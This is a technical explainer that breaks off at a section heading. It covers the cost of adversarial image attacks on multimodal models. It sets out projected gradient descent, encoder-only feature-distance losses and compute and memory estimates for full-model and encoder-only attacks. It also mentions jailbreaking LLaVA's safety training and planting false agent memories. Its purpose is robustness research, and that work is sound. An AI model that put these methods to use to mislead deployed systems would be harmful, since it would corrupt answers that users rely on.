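# The cost of white-box attacks on large multimodal models, and how attacks on one component change the threat model

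## The parts of a multimodal model and what an attacker may know

A large multimodal model is a neural network that takes in images as well as text and replies in text. People use such models to caption photographs, answer questions about documents and charts, and operate software through screenshots. An adversarial attack alters an image slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model gives a wrong reply or the reply the attacker wanted. The strongest attacks use the model's own weights to work out which pixels to change. A model can have many billions of weights, most of them in the part that handles language. The part that first processes the image is far smaller, many products share it, and often anyone can download it. Who can mount such attacks, and against which systems, depends on whether that part alone is enough.

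### One image, from pixels to text

LLaVA-1.5 is a good example because attack researchers use it often and its design is among the simplest for a multimodal model. In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built it from a public vision encoder, a public language model and a small connector between the two.

The model first resizes the image to 336 × 336 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the image consists of 338,688 numbers. These go into the vision encoder, the network that turns an image into a list of feature vectors. LLaVA-1.5 uses CLIP ViT-L/14, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions so that matching pairs get similar vectors. The encoder cuts the image into a 24 × 24 grid of 576 square patches, each 14 pixels wide, hence the 14 in its name. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) explains that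 this kind of encoder flattens each patch into a vector and then runs the vectors through layers of self-attention, which let each patch's vector take in information from all the others.

CLIP outputs 576 patch tokens, one feature vector per patch. It also outputs a class token, a single vector that summarizes the whole image. Most multimodal models pass on only the patch tokens, and the attack in *VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) relies on this.

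The projector maps CLIP's vectors from their own space into the one where the language model represents pieces of words. The original LLaVA, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), used a single matrix as its projector, while LLaVA-1.5 uses a two-layer network. The language model, a version of Vicuna with 7 or 13 billion parameters, then receives the 576 projected vectors and the user's prompt. It computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, adds one piece to the reply, and repeats until the reply is complete.

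*Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) still describes this layout of encoder, projector and language model as the typical design. Developers also still reuse one another's encoders. For example, the model in *GroundAnything* (2026) takes its encoder from Kimi K3, a much larger system. The encoder has 401 million parameters and the projector has 27 million, together roughly 9 percent of the model's total of about 4.84 billion.

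The number of patch tokens that reach the language model varies more. InternVL3.5 starts from a larger image of 448 × 448 pixels but merges each 2 × 2 block of tokens into one, which leaves 256, according to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026). LLaVA-NeXT encodes up to five views of an image separately, which can produce 2,880 tokens, according to *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026). A few models connect the parts differently. OpenFlamingo, which appears often in the attack literature, feeds image features into extra attention layers inside the language model, and some newer models have no separate encoder.

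The whole path fits on one line, in a notation that follows Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*:

output = L(M(f(image)), prompt)

Here f is the vision encoder, M the projector and L the language model. The prompt enters only at L, so f(image) is the same whatever the user asks, and an attacker who corrupts f(image) corrupts the visual input to every question about that image.

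### What 4/255 means

An adversarial perturbation, written δ, is a small change to an image's pixels, computed to make a model err. The model's output for the changed image is L(M(f(image + δ)), prompt). Attacks usually limit the size of δ by capping how far any single colour value may move, and this cap is called the perturbation budget, ε.

Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers rescale these values to between 0 and 1, which is why budgets appear as fractions of 255. With ε = 4/255, an attacker may raise or lower each value by at most four levels. For a pixel with red 120, green 64 and blue 200, the attacker can pick any red from 116 to 124, any green from 60 to 68 and any blue from 196 to 204. That makes 729 possible colours, which few people could tell apart on a screen.

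*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why such small changes can affect a model, starting with a single linear unit that multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the attacker shifts every input by ε, upward where the weight is positive and downward where it is negative. The unit's output then rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. This total grows with the number of inputs even though no input changes by more than ε, and an image has hundreds of thousands of inputs. Random noise of the same size has far less effect because its contributions mostly cancel out.

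Budgets vary widely between papers. Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, allowed 1/255 and 4/255. Mei and colleagues used 2/255 and 4/255 for their main results and up to 16/255 for attacks on models with other encoders. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, allowed 0.05 to 0.20 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 13/255 to 51/255. For comparison, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, kept most of their experiments to 16/255 or below, reasoning that people perceive such changes as faint noise at most.

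The same budget can mean different things. Zhang and colleagues report a budget of 8/255, but their formula treats it as an average over the image. Pixels on objects mentioned in a caption may change by more than eight levels, while some background pixels are limited to little more than a fifth of the budget. A reader can learn very little from a success rate without knowing the budget and the rule behind it.

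### Finding the perturbation

Nobody could set 338,688 values by trial and error. Attackers use projected gradient descent instead. They first pick a loss J, a number that rises as the attack gets closer to its goal. Backpropagation, the procedure that also trains neural networks, then yields the gradient of J: for every colour value, whether raising it would raise or lower J. The attacker moves each value one small step in the helpful direction, pulls back any value that has left the budget or the valid range, and repeats from the new image. In symbols, starting from x₀ = image:

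xₜ₊₁ = clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇J(xₜ)) )

The step size is α, and "clip" pulls each value back within the limit ε. Mei and colleagues, for instance, take 100 steps of 1/255 each. At ε = 4/255 a value can hit its limit after four steps, so the remaining steps mostly revise whether each value should be raised or lowered. Every step takes one gradient, and the compute needed for a gradient depends on how much of the model lies between J and the pixels.

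NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* applies the loop to PaliGemma 2. Given an unaltered image of a red traffic light and the question of whether to stop or go, the model answers "stop". The attacker sets J to the model's internal score for "go" minus its score for "stop". After four steps, "stop" still leads by 13.1 to 11.8. "Go" leads by 13.3 to 9.1 after eight steps and by 13.7 to 5.6 after twenty. The loop also works with "eject" in place of "go", an answer that the designer of a driving system may never have planned for.

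That was a targeted attack, in which the attacker wants one particular output and adjusts the image to make it more probable. An untargeted attack only has to make the model wrong, so J measures how improbable the correct answer has become. Untargeted attacks are much easier. Schlarmann and Hein tried both on OpenFlamingo at ε = 1/255. Under the untargeted attack, a standard caption score was 73.9 after one step and 38.6 after ten. Ten steps of the targeted attack never produced the chosen sentence. A hundred steps produced it for 12 percent of images, and 5,000 steps for 83 percent.

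These attack methods are older than multimodal chatbots. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found that tiny perturbations made image classifiers fail, and that an image computed to fool one classifier often fooled others too. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues reduced the computation to a single gradient step. Kurakin and colleagues repeated that step with clipping, then printed the altered images, photographed them with a phone and found that many still fooled the classifier. Madry and colleagues added random starting points and turned the method into the standard test of robustness. Other researchers attacked early captioning networks during this period. In 2023 several groups attacked the new multimodal models. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) describes the main results. Bailey and colleagues forced LLaVA to output exact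 strings more than 80 percent of the time. Shayegani and colleagues bypassed LLaVA's safety training without access to its language model. Dong and colleagues made Google's Bard misdescribe 22 percent of their images without access to any of Bard's weights.

### Who knows what

Those last three attacks assume very different attackers, whom the field classifies by how much they know about the victim model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has all the weights, as anyone can with an open model. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the victim's internals and must either query it repeatedly or compute the perturbation on a surrogate, another model that the attacker has, and hope that the image transfers to the victim. Gray-box attacks cover everything in between.

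Papers are inconsistent in how they label attacks that use only a vision encoder. Zini and colleagues assume full access to the victim's encoder and call this white-box, while Mei and colleagues assume the same access and call it gray-box. Zhang and colleagues also compute gradients through an encoder, but they use a public CLIP chosen without knowing what the victim contains, and they call this black-box. All three attacks run much the same kind of computation, but only the first two assume access to the victim's own encoder.

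| Work | What the attacker holds | Authors' label | Label from here on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schlarmann and Hein | All of the victim's weights | White-box | White-box |
| Zini and colleagues | The victim's vision encoder | White-box | Gray-box |
| Mei and colleagues, main experiments | The victim's vision encoder | Gray-box | Gray-box |
| Zhang and colleagues | A public encoder, with the victim's unknown | Black-box | Black-box |

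From here on, a white-box attacker knows the victim's full model, a gray-box attacker knows its encoder but not its language model, and a black-box attacker knows no part of it, even with many surrogate models. These labels describe what the attacker knows, while "full-model" and "encoder-only" describe which parts of the model the gradients pass through. An encoder-only attack can therefore be white-box or gray-box. Zini and colleagues attacked only open models, so their attacker could have used the entire model but left most of it out to save computation. Someone attacking a closed product that contains a public encoder can use only the encoder.

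An attack labelled black-box can also use a surrogate that happens to resemble the victim. Zhang and colleagues use CLIP ViT-L/14 as their default surrogate, and one of their victims, LLaVA, uses an encoder from the same family, although the attacker is not assumed to know this.

Tallies of the literature need the same care. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, classify 36 of 65 works as black-box, 16 as white-box, 4 as gray-box and 9 as mixed. Encoder-only attacks could be counted in any of these categories, depending on how the categories are defined.

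### Counting success

The usual measure for captions is CIDEr, which compares the model's caption with captions that people wrote for the same image. It counts the runs of words they share and gives more weight to rare ones. The lowest score is 0 and there is no fixed maximum. LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters scores 115.5 on COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs. When Schlarmann and Hein shuffled human captions among 1,000 COCO images, the average score was 3, so a model that scores about 3 does no better than a human caption written for a different image.

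For questions about images, researchers measure accuracy against answers that people gave. A score reduction expresses the damage as a percentage of the score on clean images, so it can rank results differently from the drop in points. Averaged over three models at ε = 4/255, the attack of Mei and colleagues lowers accuracy from 33.3 to 8.1 on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in images, and from 66.2 to 36.3 on the more general VQAv2 set. The drop on VQAv2 is larger in points (29.9 against 25.2) but smaller as a score reduction (45.2 percent against 75.7 percent). Part of the difference probably comes from questions that a language model can get right from their wording alone, which keep accuracy above a certain level however badly the image is damaged.

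Attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the attack meets a criterion that the researchers choose. Schlarmann and Hein require the exact target sentence to appear in the output. Zini and colleagues ask a second language model whether two descriptions share the same main idea. Zhang and colleagues count correct answers that become wrong in question answering and classification, but use a model to judge captions. A judge that rarely accepts two descriptions as equivalent inflates the measured success rate of untargeted attacks and deflates that of targeted ones.

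No formula converts one measure into another. A score reduction of 50 percent could mean that half the captions are ruined and the rest untouched, or that every caption is somewhat worse, and the success rate would be very different in those two cases. Success rates from different attacks are not directly comparable either. Schlarmann and Hein made OpenFlamingo say "Please reset your password" on 52 percent of images, and Zini and colleagues steered the Granite-Vision model to a chosen description on 41 to 47 percent. The rates are similar, but the first attack used the full model, counted as a success only if the model produced the exact words, and changed no colour value by more than one level. The second used only the encoder, had to match only the gist of the description, and could make changes at least twelve times as large.

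## What it costs to compute gradients through the whole model

Each step of projected gradient descent runs the model forward once to compute the loss and backward once to compute the gradient. The total compute for an adversarial image is therefore the compute for one step multiplied by the number of steps. Anyone who knows a model's size and token counts can estimate the compute and memory required, which vary greatly between models.

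### Four operations per parameter

Vision encoders and language models are usually transformers, networks whose parameters are almost all in large matrices. A layer computes y = Wx, where x is the vector for one token and W is the layer's matrix. This takes one multiplication and one addition for every entry of W, so a forward pass through a network with N parameters takes about 2N operations per token.

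The backward pass works from the loss back to the pixels. At a layer y = Wx, it multiplies g, the gradient of the loss with respect to y, by Wᵀ to get the gradient with respect to x. This product uses every entry of W once more, which takes another 2N operations per token. Training also requires the gradient with respect to W, to update the weights. That takes a third product of the same size, for a total of about 6N operations per token. An attacker changes only the image, so each attack step takes about 4N operations per token.

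*Beyond Random Starts* (2026), which covers attacks computed on frozen vision encoders, uses the same accounting. A forward pass through its three encoders takes about 0.09 trillion operations, and the backward pass takes about as many because it computes gradients only for the input.

The attacker appends a reply to the prompt, and a single forward pass then gives the probability of every token in that reply, so the model does not have to generate one. The appended reply is the one the attacker wants in a targeted attack, and the correct answer in an untargeted attack.

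For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the encoder has about 0.3 billion parameters and processes 577 tokens, one for each patch plus the class token. The language model has about 6.7 billion parameters. It receives the 576 image tokens and the text, say 640 tokens in all with a short question and answer. One step then costs:

encoder: 4 × 0.3 billion × 577 ≈ 0.7 trillion operations

language model: 4 × 6.7 billion × 640 ≈ 17 trillion operations

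A full-model step takes about 18 trillion operations, compared with 0.7 trillion for a step through the encoder alone. The projector adds a negligible number of operations.

These figures leave out the comparisons between tokens in self-attention, which involve no parameters and grow with the square of the number of tokens. At LLaVA's size, they add a few percent to the language model's computation and about a tenth to the encoder's. Their share is larger for long documents or videos. Text placed before the image requires less computation than text placed after it. The language model processes tokens from left to right, so its results for the earlier text don't depend on the image, and the attacker can compute them once and reuse them at every step.

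### What has to fit in memory

The graphics card has to hold the weights. At the usual two bytes per parameter, LLaVA-1.5-7B takes about 14 GB, including 0.6 GB for the encoder. Training takes far more, but an attacker doesn't need the extra memory. For each parameter, the popular Adam optimizer keeps two running averages, on top of the gradient and usually a more precise copy of the weight. This brings the total for training to around 16 bytes per parameter, or about 110 GB for LLaVA.

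The card also has to hold activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass. The backward pass needs many of these, since the slope of a curved function depends on the point at which the forward pass evaluated it. The matrices themselves are an exception. Wᵀg does not contain x, so with frozen weights the software can throw away the inputs to every matrix product. It must keep the inputs to the normalization steps, the attention and the nonlinear functions in each layer. In a language model like LLaVA's, that comes to very roughly 14 stored numbers per token for each of the 4,096 channels in a layer. As a formula:

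activation memory ≈ layers × tokens × channels × 14 × bytes per number

With 32 layers, 640 tokens and two bytes per number, one image takes about 2.3 GB of memory. Processing two images at once doubles this, and older attention code also increases it because it stores a score for every pair of tokens.

Gradient checkpointing reduces this memory but requires more compute. The software stores only the vectors that enter each layer. When the backward pass reaches a layer, the software repeats that layer's forward computation, uses the intermediate results and discards them. For LLaVA, the stored vectors take up about 0.17 GB, and the layer in progress needs less than 0.1 GB more. Repeating the forward pass adds 2N operations per token, so a step takes 6N instead of 4N, an increase of 50%.

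Checkpointing does not reduce the memory that the weights take up. If they do not fit on the attacker's GPU, the attacker has to split them across several GPUs or load each layer from main memory as it is needed, which is slow.

Most of the largest open models are mixtures of experts. Many of their layers contain a large number of sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Only the chosen experts do any arithmetic, so the N in 4N is the number of active parameters. Memory still has to hold all the experts, since different tokens go to different ones.

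Kimi K3's total and active parameter counts differ widely. Kimi (2026), Moonshot AI's model brand, announced K3 as the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters. The model card lists 104 billion active parameters per token, with 16 of 896 experts chosen for each token. If the router spread 640 tokens evenly, each expert in a layer would receive about 11 of them, so an attacker could leave out almost no experts.

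K3's weights come in a format that uses about four bits each, but they still occupy at least 1.4 TB. They would fill five of NVIDIA's B300 cards, which hold 288 GB each, and the attack would need additional memory for activations. K3's vision encoder has 401 million parameters, which take up only 0.8 GB at two bytes each, so it would run on an ordinary laptop.

### How much of a step goes to the language model

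Dividing the language model's cost by the encoder's cancels the factor of 4:

compute ratio ≈ (N_L × T_L) / (N_V × T_V)

N_L and N_V are the numbers of parameters in the language model and the vision encoder, and T_L and T_V are the numbers of tokens each processes. Papers on encoder-only attacks tend to report only parameter counts. Zini and colleagues, for example, report that the encoder makes up between 1.6 and 18 percent of the parameters in the four models they attacked. Token counts can affect the compute required just as much.

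In LLaVA-1.5-7B the two token counts are nearly equal, so the ratio stays close to the parameter ratio, at about 25 to 1.

Qwen2.5-VL, a family of open models from Alibaba, works differently. Its encoder is large, at 670 million parameters, and its projector merges each 2 × 2 block of patches into one token. The language model therefore processes only a quarter as many image tokens as the encoder does. The smallest version has 3.7 billion parameters in total, which leaves about 3 billion for the language model:

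(3 / 0.67) × (1 / 4) ≈ 1.1

On this model, including the language model about doubles the compute for a step, although an estimate based on parameter count alone would be more than a fivefold increase. The 72-billion-parameter version uses the same encoder, and its ratio of language-model compute to encoder compute is (72 / 0.67) × (1 / 4), or about 27. Text tokens raise both figures somewhat, especially when the image is small and the prompt is long.

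| Model | Language model (active parameters) | Encoder parameters | Image tokens per patch | Compute ratio | All weights | Encoder weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6.7 billion | 0.3 billion | 1 | 25 | 14 GB | 0.6 GB |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3 billion | 0.67 billion | 1/4 | 1.1 | 7.4 GB | 1.3 GB |
| Model in *GroundAnything* | 4.4 billion | 0.4 billion | 1/4 | 2.8 | 9.7 GB | 0.8 GB |
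| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 72 billion | 0.67 billion | 1/4 | 27 | 145 GB | 1.3 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 0.4 billion | 1/4 (assumed) | 65 | 1,400 GB | 0.8 GB |

The table counts two bytes per parameter, except for K3's full set of weights, where it counts half a byte. K3's ratio depends on an assumption about whether it merges image patches. The model in *GroundAnything*, which shares K3's encoder, merges up to 4,096 patches into 1,024 tokens. K3's ratio is about 65 if it merges patches the same way, and about 260 if it passes on every patch.

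An attack that uses only the encoder needs the same computing resources for the small Qwen model as for the large one. It also needs the same resources for K3 as for the model in *GroundAnything*, although K3 has almost 600 times as many parameters.

With 104 billion active parameters, K3 needs only about 1.4 times as much compute per gradient step as the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, but its weights take roughly ten times the memory. For an outsider with limited hardware, memory is the harder obstacle.

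Apart from their size, models like K3 may be harder to attack because they always write out a chain of reasoning before the answer. An attacker who wants a particular answer cannot simply append it to the prompt, because its probability depends on reasoning that the model has yet to write, and gradients cannot pass through the sampling of words. The attacker could write plausible reasoning and optimize for both that and the answer, or average over many samples. Either approach increases T_L and probably the number of steps.

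### Steps, questions and tasks

Attacks differ far more in the number of steps they take than in the computation per step. The untargeted attack by Mei and colleagues uses 100 steps, though 10 are enough to do most of the damage. The exact-sentence attack by Schlarmann and Hein needed 5,000 steps to succeed on most images. On LLaVA, at 18 trillion operations per step, 100 steps would take 1.8 quadrillion operations and 5,000 steps would take 90 quadrillion.

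An attacker also has to rerun a full-model attack more often, because its loss contains a particular question and answer, and the resulting perturbation suits that pair. Mei and colleagues tested how well such perturbations transfer between tasks. They used APGD, a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its step size automatically, to attack LLaVA-1.5-7B on COCO captions, VQAv2 and OK-VQA, whose questions require outside knowledge. They then evaluated each set of perturbed images on all three datasets.

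| Perturbation computed for | COCO captions | VQAv2 | OK-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 115.5 | 74.5 | 58.9 |
| COCO captions | 13.1 | 45.9 | 25.7 |
| VQAv2 | 58.5 | 25.3 | 41.7 |
| OK-VQA | 43.8 | 53.3 | 14.6 |

Each perturbation does the most damage on the task it was computed for. Images computed for VQAv2 leave about half of the caption score intact, while images computed for captions leave about a ninth. But the caption perturbations also cut OK-VQA accuracy by more than half, so an attacker who only wants a less reliable model can do some damage on other tasks without extra computation. An attacker who wants the strongest result on every task has to run the attack once per task, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of tasks.

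The alternative is to optimize a single perturbation for many questions at once. CroPA, a method by Luo and colleagues, does this by adjusting the prompts during the attack so that the perturbation does not come to depend on their wording. The encoder still runs only once per step, but the language model has to run once for each question. For P questions, a step costs:

4 × (N_V × T_V + P × N_L × T_L)

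With ten questions, a full-model step on LLaVA takes about 250 times as much compute as a step through the encoder. The compute for an encoder-only attack does not grow with the number of questions.

Attackers can also need fewer steps if they start from a better perturbation than random noise. *Beyond Random Starts* introduces SPARK, a network trained to generate an initial perturbation for each image. With five encoders as surrogates, 100 steps from SPARK's starting point work about as well as 300 steps from a random one. Training SPARK takes about 13 quintillion operations, so it reduces total computation only for an attacker who alters more than roughly 22,000 images.

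An attack can take a lot of compute even when it doesn't involve a language model. By the same calculation, the 300-step attack on five encoders takes 893 trillion operations per image, about as many as 50 full-model steps on LLaVA.

### The measurements of Zini and colleagues

Zini and colleagues ran both kinds of attack on Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Granite-Vision, an IBM model of about 3 billion parameters, using an NVIDIA H100 card with 80 GB of memory. Attacks through the whole model used 44 to 47 percent of the card's memory (about 35–38 GB), while encoder-only attacks used 13 to 16 percent (about 10–13 GB).

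The models' weights account for only 6 to 7 GB of the memory used in the full-model runs. Activations probably took up most of the memory, in which case checkpointing would have cut it sharply. The encoder-only runs also used much more memory than the encoder's weights, which take about 1 GB, perhaps because the whole model stayed on the GPU to describe the finished image. An attacker who loads only the encoder should need less. Mei and colleagues recorded 3.13 GB for an attack on CLIP itself, in a test where CLIP matched images with captions.

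On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the encoder-only attack produced an adversarial image in about 100 seconds, while the full-model attack ran for more than 20 minutes without producing one. The full-model attack therefore ran at least 12 times as long, although the arithmetic for this model gives a factor of only about 2 per step.

The cost of a step can therefore explain only a small part of the difference. The length of an unsuccessful run depends on how long the researchers were willing to wait. The difference also reflects a harder optimization problem. The encoder-only attack moves the image's features toward those of another image, and the remaining distance can be measured directly at each step. Optimizing a loss on the language model's output means raising the probability of particular words through dozens more layers. Zini and colleagues do not describe that loss or say how many full-model runs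 they tried, and a better-tuned version might have succeeded.

Even the encoder-only attack's 100 seconds is longer than its gradients should take. The attack runs for 50 steps, an average of two seconds each. For an image of around 1,000 patches, a step through Qwen's encoder needs fewer than 3 trillion operations, which an H100 can perform in about a hundredth of a second. Something other than the gradient, such as image processing, model loading or slow code, must have taken up most of the time. With that much overhead, the timings are weak evidence of how long it takes to compute gradients through either the encoder or the whole model.

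### The measurements of Mei and colleagues

Mei and colleagues timed several attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B with an NVIDIA A6000, an older workstation card. Two of the attacks, APGD and a stronger ensemble attack from Schlarmann and Hein's work, use the whole model. They also timed VT-Attack, an earlier method aimed at the encoder's output, and VEAttack, their own encoder-only method. A lower score means the attack did more damage.

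| Attack | COCO score | Hours | Flickr30k score | Hours | TextVQA accuracy | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 115.5 | 1.33 | 77.5 | 0.3 | 37.1 | 0.42 |
| APGD, whole model | 13.1 | 25.5 | 9.5 | 5.2 | 8.1 | 22.7 |
| Ensemble, whole model | 3.1 | 41.9 | 1.2 | 14.3 | 0.0 | 37.8 |
| VT-Attack, 1,000 steps | 12.2 | 65.0 | 12.3 | 13.3 | 10.0 | 64.8 |
| VEAttack, 100 steps, ε = 4/255 | 7.1 | 8.5 | 6.3 | 1.7 | 10.1 | 6.7 |
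| VEAttack, 50 steps, ε = 8/255 | 5.5 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 1.1 | 9.4 | 4.1 |

The ensemble attack does the most damage on all three datasets. It reduces the caption score to 3.1, the level of a mismatched caption, and leaves no correct answers on TextVQA. VEAttack damages captions almost as much but leaves about 10 percent accuracy on TextVQA. Like the ensemble attack, APGD uses the whole model, but it damages captions less than VEAttack does. This is likely because APGD lowers the probability of a given reference caption, and the model can often describe the same scene in other words.

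VEAttack is about three times as fast as APGD on COCO and five times as fast as the ensemble. The paper reports an eightfold speedup over the ensemble, but that figure is for the 50-step version of VEAttack, which uses twice the perturbation budget. VT-Attack is the slowest attack on COCO and TextVQA because it takes 1,000 steps.

A factor of three to five is far below the factor of 26 that the arithmetic gives for a full-model step against an encoder-only step. Part of the discrepancy comes from evaluation time, which we can estimate from VEAttack's two rows because a larger budget does not slow down a step. On COCO, the extra 50 steps take 3.2 hours, so 100 steps should take 6.4 hours. That leaves 2.1 hours for everything else, not far from the 1.33 hours LLaVA needs to caption the clean images. With those 2.1 hours subtracted from each total, APGD takes 3.7 times as long as VEAttack and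 the ensemble takes 6.2 times as long. The full-model hours are estimates, because Mei and colleagues ran those attacks on a subset and scaled up the time.

A second experiment compares step times more cleanly. Mei and colleagues added a term to VEAttack's loss that disturbs the language model's hidden states, so each gradient had to pass through both the language model and the vision encoder.

| Loss covers | Dataset | Score at 2/255 | Score at 4/255 | Time |
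|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | COCO | 10.8 | 7.1 | 51 min 38 s |
| Encoder and language model | COCO | 12.3 | 7.3 | 3 h 11 min |
| Encoder | Flickr30k | 10.7 | 6.3 | 49 min 59 s |
| Encoder and language model | Flickr30k | 10.1 | 5.4 | 3 h 9 min |

On Flickr30k the runtime rose by 278 percent and the scores fell by less than one point. On COCO the runtime rose by about as much and the attack became slightly weaker. Mei and colleagues conclude that the language model adds little to the attack. Their result supports this for one loss, which pushes hidden states away from their clean values without taking the model's output text into account. The ensemble attack uses the correct answers, and it does cause damage that VEAttack does not, most clearly on TextVQA.

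In this experiment, too, a step through both parts took only about four times as long as a step through the encoder. The remaining gap to 26 probably comes from how efficiently each computation uses the card. If the runs covered the 500 images that Mei and colleagues normally attack, the encoder-only version performed about 11 trillion operations per second and the joint version nearly 80 trillion. An A6000 can reach 80 trillion only with 16-bit numbers and large matrices. Small encoders leave much of a card idle, especially if the software runs them at 32-bit precision. An attacker who processed many images at once at lower precision would probably get a larger speedup from attacking only the encoder than these measurements show.

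The published operation counts do not help to resolve this. The paper lists 99.3 billion operations for a clean run, 9.93 trillion for APGD and 2.59 trillion for VEAttack, and describes each as the cost of one forward pass. APGD's figure is exactly 100 times the clean one, so it looks like a total over 100 steps. VEAttack's figure is the same for 50 steps as for 100, so it looks like the cost of a single pass. But it is too high for that, since a forward pass through LLaVA's encoder takes about 0.35 trillion operations, or 0.7 trillion with the backward pass included. The clean figure is too low by a factor of about 90, since a forward pass through all of LLaVA with 640 tokens takes about 9 trillion operations. No single way of counting reproduces all the published figures, so the hours are the better guide.

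Encoder-only attacks can also be slow. *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* (2026) alters images to plant false information in the long-term memory of AI agents. Its attack runs 1,000 steps against three CLIP encoders and takes 10 to 15 minutes per image on an NVIDIA RTX 3090, a consumer card with 24 GB of memory. A 100-step attack on the whole of LLaVA should take less time on better hardware.

### Where full-model attacks are affordable

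Computing the full gradient takes little time for a single image and a small open model. At the nearly 80 trillion operations per second estimated for the A6000, 100 steps on LLaVA-1.5-7B take less than half a minute, and 5,000 steps take about 20 minutes.

Researchers therefore routinely run such attacks when the goal requires them. *LingoLoop Attack* (2025) perturbs images so that a model keeps generating text instead of ending its reply. The attack depends on how likely the language model is to end its output at each point, so the loss has to include the language model. The experiments cover four open models with language models of roughly 3 to 7 billion parameters, including two versions of Qwen2.5-VL. At 300 steps per image, attacking 400 images on each of the four models takes 480,000 steps.

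Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Spike*, attacked activation spikes, which occur in some multimodal models when a few image tokens develop activations thousands of times larger than normal. The spikes form at a particular layer, often well into the language model, and the attack computes gradients from there back to the pixels. On a model with 4 billion parameters, each step took about 0.07 seconds on an NVIDIA B200, a recent data-center card. A run over 3,900 images took about 23 hours on one card, or 21 seconds per image, even though every failed attempt continued to the step limit. A perturbation budget of 1/255 was enough to create or remove spikes in nine of the ten models that have them. The models' yes/no answers stayed the same in 93 to 100 percent of attempts, so a user would rarely have noticed the attack.

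Ngnawé and colleagues also fitted Qwen2.5-VL-72B on a single card. Its weights take 145 GB, and by the formula above, its activations for an ordinary photograph add about 6 GB. A step needs around 90 trillion operations, which a B200 can perform in a fraction of a second. Anyone who can rent the card should therefore be able to run a hundred steps against a model of this size in well under a minute.

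Computing the full gradient takes a lot of compute when it has to be repeated many times. The hours reported by Mei and colleagues show that testing a model on thousands of images across several tasks takes days on one graphics card. Adversarial training multiplies the computation further, because the developer has to attack every training image afresh. At K3's size, even a single image requires a server with more than a terabyte of graphics memory and software that can backpropagate through the model. Programs built to serve models to users generally cannot do this.

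Outsiders cannot compute the full gradient of a closed model because they lack the language model's weights. They can still compute a step through a public encoder, which takes under a trillion operations for one the size of LLaVA's.

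## How an attack on the vision encoder alone works

Instead of a loss on the model's answer, an encoder-only attack uses a loss on the encoder's output, f(image + δ), which measures how far the features have moved. Zini and colleagues use about the simplest formulas possible. D is the average squared difference between two sets of features, and the attacker does one of two things:

untargeted: increase D( f(image + δ), f(image) )

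targeted: decrease D( f(image + δ), f(chosen image) )

The attacker runs the encoder once on the clean image or the chosen image, stores the features, and then runs projected gradient descent with D as the loss. The untargeted version must start from a slightly perturbed image, because at δ = 0 the two sets of features are identical, so D is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. Zini and colleagues add random noise about a millionth of the colour range in size, which is enough to make the gradient nonzero.

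The attacker no longer needs the prompt, the correct answer, the projector or the language model. Because the perturbation doesn't depend on the prompt, the same one can be used for every question about the image. The attacker can use any photograph, even without a correct answer to go with it, because the loss compares the perturbed image with the original. Keeping the projector and the language model secret, or replacing the language model with a newer one, doesn't change how the attacker computes the perturbation.

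The attacker still needs the encoder's exact weights, so a public copy is enough only if the developer left the encoder unchanged, as many did. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Security Threat of Compressed Projectors in Large Vision-Language Models* that LLaVA, BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 all kept their public encoders frozen during training.

The drawback of an encoder-only attack is that the attacker tracks only how far the features have moved, whereas a full-model attack tracks the probability of the correct answer at every step. In the multi-task test by Mei and colleagues, one set of encoder-only perturbations from VEAttack lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's scores to 7.1 on COCO captions, 38.4 on VQAv2 and 21.9 on OK-VQA. On each task, this did more damage than full-model perturbations computed for a different task. But full-model perturbations computed for the same task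 lowered the scores further on both question sets, to 25.3 on VQAv2 and 14.6 on OK-VQA.

### An idea from transfer learning

The same attack worked on image classifiers years earlier. Developers often built a classifier by freezing most layers of a public pretrained network and training only the last few on their own data. In 2018, Bolun Wang and colleagues showed that anyone with the public network could attack such a classifier. They altered an image until its features at the last frozen layer matched those of an image from another class. The developer's private layers then received nearly the same input for both images, so they tended to give both the same label. Sabour and colleagues had already found in 2015 that a faint perturbation could make a network's internal features for one image resemble those for a very different image.

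Later attacks also did not need a target. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them. One maximizes the distance between clean and altered features in a pretrained network, which is VEAttack's basic objective. Another, dispersion reduction, reduces the variation within a feature map, which makes it harder for later layers to distinguish one part of the image from another.

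A multimodal model has the same layout, but with a language model in place of the classifier's few small layers. It was therefore unclear whether the old attack would still work. The output of a single trained layer depends almost entirely on the image features it receives, while a language model with billions of parameters can also use the question and what it has learned about what scenes usually contain.

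### Class token or patch tokens

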